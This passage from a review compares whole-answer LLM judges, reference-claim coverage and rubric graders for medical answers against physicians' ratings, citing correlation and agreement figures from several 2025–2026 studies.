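| Whole-answer grade without a reference | None | 1 |
| Whole-answer grade with a reference | About 2 hours | 1 |
| Reference coverage | About 2¼ hours | 1 to 8, depending on whether the matcher checks claims together |
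| Rubric | 10 to 20 hours | 30, with one call per criterion |

The rubric figure includes time spent writing and reviewing the case, so it overstates how long it takes to add a rubric to an existing question. Even so, writing 30 criteria takes much longer than checking eight claims.

Model calls cost little compared with expert time. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about 0.8 cents per answer for grading by GPT-4 and 0.2 cents for GPT-4o. Grading 1,000 answers once would therefore cost between $2 and $8, and 30 calls per answer would cost between $69 and $249 if every call cost the same. K-QA's experts cost $29,500 for 201 questions, so the choice of method should depend on expert time, and the number of calls hardly matters.

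A language model could write the rubric instead, but the grading would probably be less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark in which judges were about 27% more accurate with criteria written by experts than with criteria written by a model.

### Whole-answer grades compared with physicians' grades

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests. They wrote 25 questions that patients ask about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare diseases, and had seven language models answer them. Three physicians who specialise in these diseases rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's answers had the highest average rating, 4.77, so the researchers used them as the reference answers and tested the judges on the other 150.

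The table shows the rank correlation between each judge's grades and the physicians' average rating.

| Judge | With a reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.758 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.596 | 0.409 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.552 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.506 | 0.183 |

BERTScore reached 0.406, and the three scores based on matching words reached 0.24 to 0.36. A reference answer helped every judge except Qwen3, and it helped most of the weaker ones a great deal. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures, about 0.66, for the two GPT models without a reference.)

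A correlation of 0.758 is high for single answers, but a specialist would probably have done better. The physicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.852, where 1 is perfect, so one physician's ratings should correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.89. The answers were also fairly easy to tell apart, because they came from small models whose quality varied widely. GPT-4 was also comparing them with reference text it had written itself, though its result without a reference suggests that this was not the main reason for its success.

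Some of the errors would matter to patients. GPT-4 gave high grades to well-structured answers that were wrong about how a disease develops or whether children can inherit it. It also penalised cautious wording that the physicians accepted. GPT-4o sometimes gave the same answer very different grades. When it graded one answer about inheritance 50 times, it gave 5 points in 52% of the runs and 1 point in 34%, even with its randomness set to zero. The physicians had given that answer full marks. GPT-4 had written it, so GPT-4o may have been comparing the text with itself.

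In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them about recovery after surgery. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded how well each answer agreed with a reference answer, from 1 to 5, without splitting either into claims. They call this grade "faithfulness". One clinician graded the same answers. The rank correlation between the clinician's grades and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.901 for unmodified Flash but only 0.734 for the best version, which combined extra training with document retrieval.

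The paper suggests that the judge may be less reliable on more complex answers, but a simpler explanation is that the best version's answers differed less in quality, which made them harder to rank. The clinician's grades had a standard deviation of 1.64 for the unmodified model and 0.69 for the best version. The unmodified model also answered all 30 questions unrelated to surgery, which it should have declined. Those failures were easy to spot and probably raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the clinician's grades for that model. Only one clinician graded the answers, so the study can't show how well two clinicians would have agreed.

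### Three languages, three different results

*HealMed* (2026) tests models on medical questions in nine languages. Its judge compares each answer with an expert-checked reference and scores it from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference, medical consensus, appropriateness and safety. To check the judge, medical experts graded 45 answers in each of three languages, Thai, Chinese and Japanese (three models answering 15 questions).

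| | Thai | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance with experts | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Judge's grade within one point of experts' | 95.6% | 88.9% | 64.4% |
| Experts' average grade | 3.84 | 4.36 | 4.68 |
| Judge's average grade | 3.85 | 3.92 | 3.93 |

Concordance measures how closely the scores themselves match, so a judge that is consistently too harsh gets a low value even if it ranks the answers well. The judge's averages were almost the same in all three languages, while the experts' averages differed by 0.84 points. Different experts graded each language, so the low result for Japanese may reflect generous graders as much as the judge's grasp of Japanese. The Japanese experts' average was also close to the maximum, which left little variation for the judge to match.

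The mismatch makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The judge scored models 0.09 to 0.36 points lower in six of the other languages than in English. The gap between the judge's and the experts' scores in Japanese was 0.76 points, more than twice the largest of those drops. Only the drops in Swahili (0.94 points) and Zulu (1.26) were larger than that gap.

Claim counts can also be too harsh, as GPT-4o's were at TREC. But an evaluator can look at the rejected claims to see where the matcher was too strict, which isn't possible with only an average of 3.93.

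### Errors that one verdict overlooks

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) graded answers only as right or wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared 743 answers to open-ended exam questions with the official answers, and medical experts judged the same 743. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed moderately well with the experts (kappa 0.65). The experts agreed with each other much better (0.92) on a set of control questions, after the researchers excluded one expert as an outlier.

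The judge was also more lenient than the experts, accepting 270 answers to their 220. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found that the judge had relied heavily on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors in the extra content. A judge given a reference answer can therefore overlook additions almost as a coverage score does, which weakens the expected advantage of having it read the whole answer.

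LLM judges do worse without a reference or rubric. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists chose the better of two answers to clinicians' real questions, and language models judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which AI tool was best but differed significantly on how the others ranked. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its average correlation with the specialists was negative (Kendall's tau of −0.20).

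*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of 134 studies published up to February 2026, gives a more favourable picture. LLM judges agreed with experts in a median of 83% of cases, with a median kappa of 0.78 and a median correlation of 0.69. Each median comes from only 10 to 13 of the studies. The medians also can't show which method is better, because they combine results from several methods. The agreement figure, for example, includes both VeriFact's checks of single claims and whole-answer grades.

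The review reports that judges usually agree better with experts on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones. One ensemble of judges reached 90% agreement on adequacy and safety in lung cancer care, while agreement in a study of mental health counselling was 73%. The choice of human standard can affect agreement even more. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

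### Rubric graders compared with physicians

HealthBench's developers checked their grader, GPT-4.1, on 60,896 examples of whether an answer met a physician's criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of seven themes. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and never in the bottom third. This is strong evidence that a model can apply criteria about as consistently as physicians can, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover everything important. The criteria often failed to catch the corrupted answers that Farrow and colleagues tested, especially on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on clinicians' real chats.

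The choice of grading model seems to matter less with a rubric. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations in China, had three models from different companies apply 1,797 criteria to answers in 200 cases. The average scores they gave differed by less than 3%, and each model agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as with the other models. The physicians graded slightly more generously than the models did.

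In ClinConsensus, two groups of physicians and three graders applied the same criteria to answers from 11 models. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common label.

| Grader | Agreement with group 1 | Agreement with group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 |
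| Qwen3 8B | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on physicians' labels | 0.844 | 0.808 |

The two groups of physicians agreed with each other at 0.772 on average across the 11 models. A small model trained on about 52,000 examples from physicians therefore matched either group better than the groups matched each other. The gain was larger for group 1, mostly residents, than for group 2, mostly more senior physicians.

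The grader's training data included no answers from the 11 models, but it apparently included the same cases, since the physicians had labelled answers from 23 models to the same 250 cases. The grader may have learned how physicians interpret the criteria for those cases. A test on new cases would show whether the gain carries over to them.

GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. This lowered the models' scores more than it changed their ranking. On the full benchmark, four models were in the top five under both GPT-5.1 and the trained grader.

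A more basic problem is that good physicians may not write answers that satisfy a long rubric. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and their answers met only 34% of the criteria when graded by other physicians. The 11 language models met between 40% and 52%, even when graded by the stricter GPT-5.1. The comparison is inexact because the models answered all 2,500 cases, but it suggests that a 30-item rubric rewards thoroughness that physicians don't normally aim for. Reference coverage is similarly biased towards whatever the expert listed, though must-have labels limit this bias.

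Some criteria are also much easier to meet than others. Models met 60% of the general criteria, such as giving a disclaimer, but only 39% of those about the medical content of the case. ClinConsensus therefore reports a second score that gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least ten criteria. All 30 criteria count equally, so neither score reflects how serious an error is.

### Why there is no direct winner

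Zhao and colleagues' correlation of 0.758 for whole-answer grading, compared with 0.47 for MedRAGChecker's claim-based score, does not show that whole-answer grading is better. MedRAGChecker measured whether documents supported the claims, not how much of the reference answer was covered. Correlations for whole-answer grades also vary widely between studies, and in MORQA the best averaged only 0.40 to 0.43.

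Chen and colleagues used both methods on MedFaith-Eval but compared each with a different set of physicians' judgements. *LiveMedBench* (2026) has a better design. GPT-4.1 grades the same answers both with a rubric and as a whole, and the study compares both sets of scores with the average of the same two physicians' scores. However, the study doesn't test reference claims, and it tells the whole-answer judge to assess only "general quality", which gives the rubric an advantage.

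*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) matches the instructions more closely. Its two main prompts require the same three-way verdict and 1-to-5 score, but only one has the judge split the answer into claims first. Because that prompt splits the model's answer and not the reference, it tests something closer to answer precision than coverage.

Tests with known errors don't need expert ratings, and each method did better on some of them. Listing the facts first helped judges find omissions in Fox and colleagues' medical notes, but reading the whole summary worked better on MontageLie's reordered stories.

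Settling the question for reference coverage would take a fairly large study. Suppose one method's scores correlate with physicians' ratings at 0.75, the other's correlate at 0.70, and the two sets of scores correlate with each other at 0.70. The study would then need about 740 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the methods, roughly five times as many as Zhao and colleagues used to test their judges.

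### The best case for each method

The best argument for whole-answer grading is that an answer can be good without resembling the reference. A judge can credit a reasonable alternative treatment, notice that advice is in the wrong order and lower the grade sharply for one dangerous sentence. A claim count can't do any of this without extra rules. So far, though, judges don't do these things reliably. In MORQA, for example, GPT-4o gave low grades to doctors' answers that other doctors accepted.

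Claim scores are easier for people to check and correct than whole-answer grades. To find out whether a whole-answer grade of 3 out of 5 is fair, a physician has to regrade the answer. If the matcher rejects two of five claims, the physician can check those two verdicts in a minute. The physician can also rewrite a badly worded claim, which corrects the scores for every model. A whole-answer prompt can ask the judge to explain its grade, but the explanation might not give the judge's actual reasons.

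Rubrics have some of the advantages of both methods, because each verdict is still narrow but a criterion can concern urgency or harm. An organisation that already has a claim list can get much of this benefit with little extra work by adding two or three criteria per question, such as "tells the patient to seek care the same day" or "does not recommend a second anti-inflammatory drug".

### Which method suits which job

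Reference coverage with must-have labels is the natural choice for finding what an answer is missing, because it shows which points to add. A rubric does this too but takes more work. A whole-answer grade for completeness can flag a poor answer but doesn't show what to add.

All three methods can rank models if experts have supplied a reference or criteria. GPT-4o's whole-answer grades ranked the six models in Zhao and colleagues' study in the same order as the physicians did, which a random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of doing. GPT-4's grades swapped two adjacent models. Claim scores did about as well on MedFaith-Eval's eight models. Whole-answer grading is the cheapest method, but the judge should not come from the same family as a model it ranks.

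The evaluator should also check each quality separately. Zhao and colleagues tested only accuracy, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 can grade completeness or tone. *AI Consilium* (2026) makes the same recommendation. It cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians on only some of the eleven criteria.

No method here is reliable enough to screen for dangerous answers on its own. When Zhao and colleagues divided the answers into accurate (4 or 5) and less accurate (1 to 3), the best judge's correlation with the physicians fell to 0.51. In *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025) found that two small open models each caught only two of the nine invented details that experts had identified in one model's summaries. With only nine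 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 60%, but even 60% would be too low for a safety check. Larger models would probably do better.

Rubric criteria with heavy penalties are the best protection against dangers that physicians can foresee. Catching unforeseen ones, such as the paracetamol dose in answer C, still requires checking the answer's extra claims against another source. A whole-answer judge can provide a second opinion with little extra work. If any of these checks flags a problem, a clinician should read the answer. Clinicians should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many dangerous answers the checks miss.
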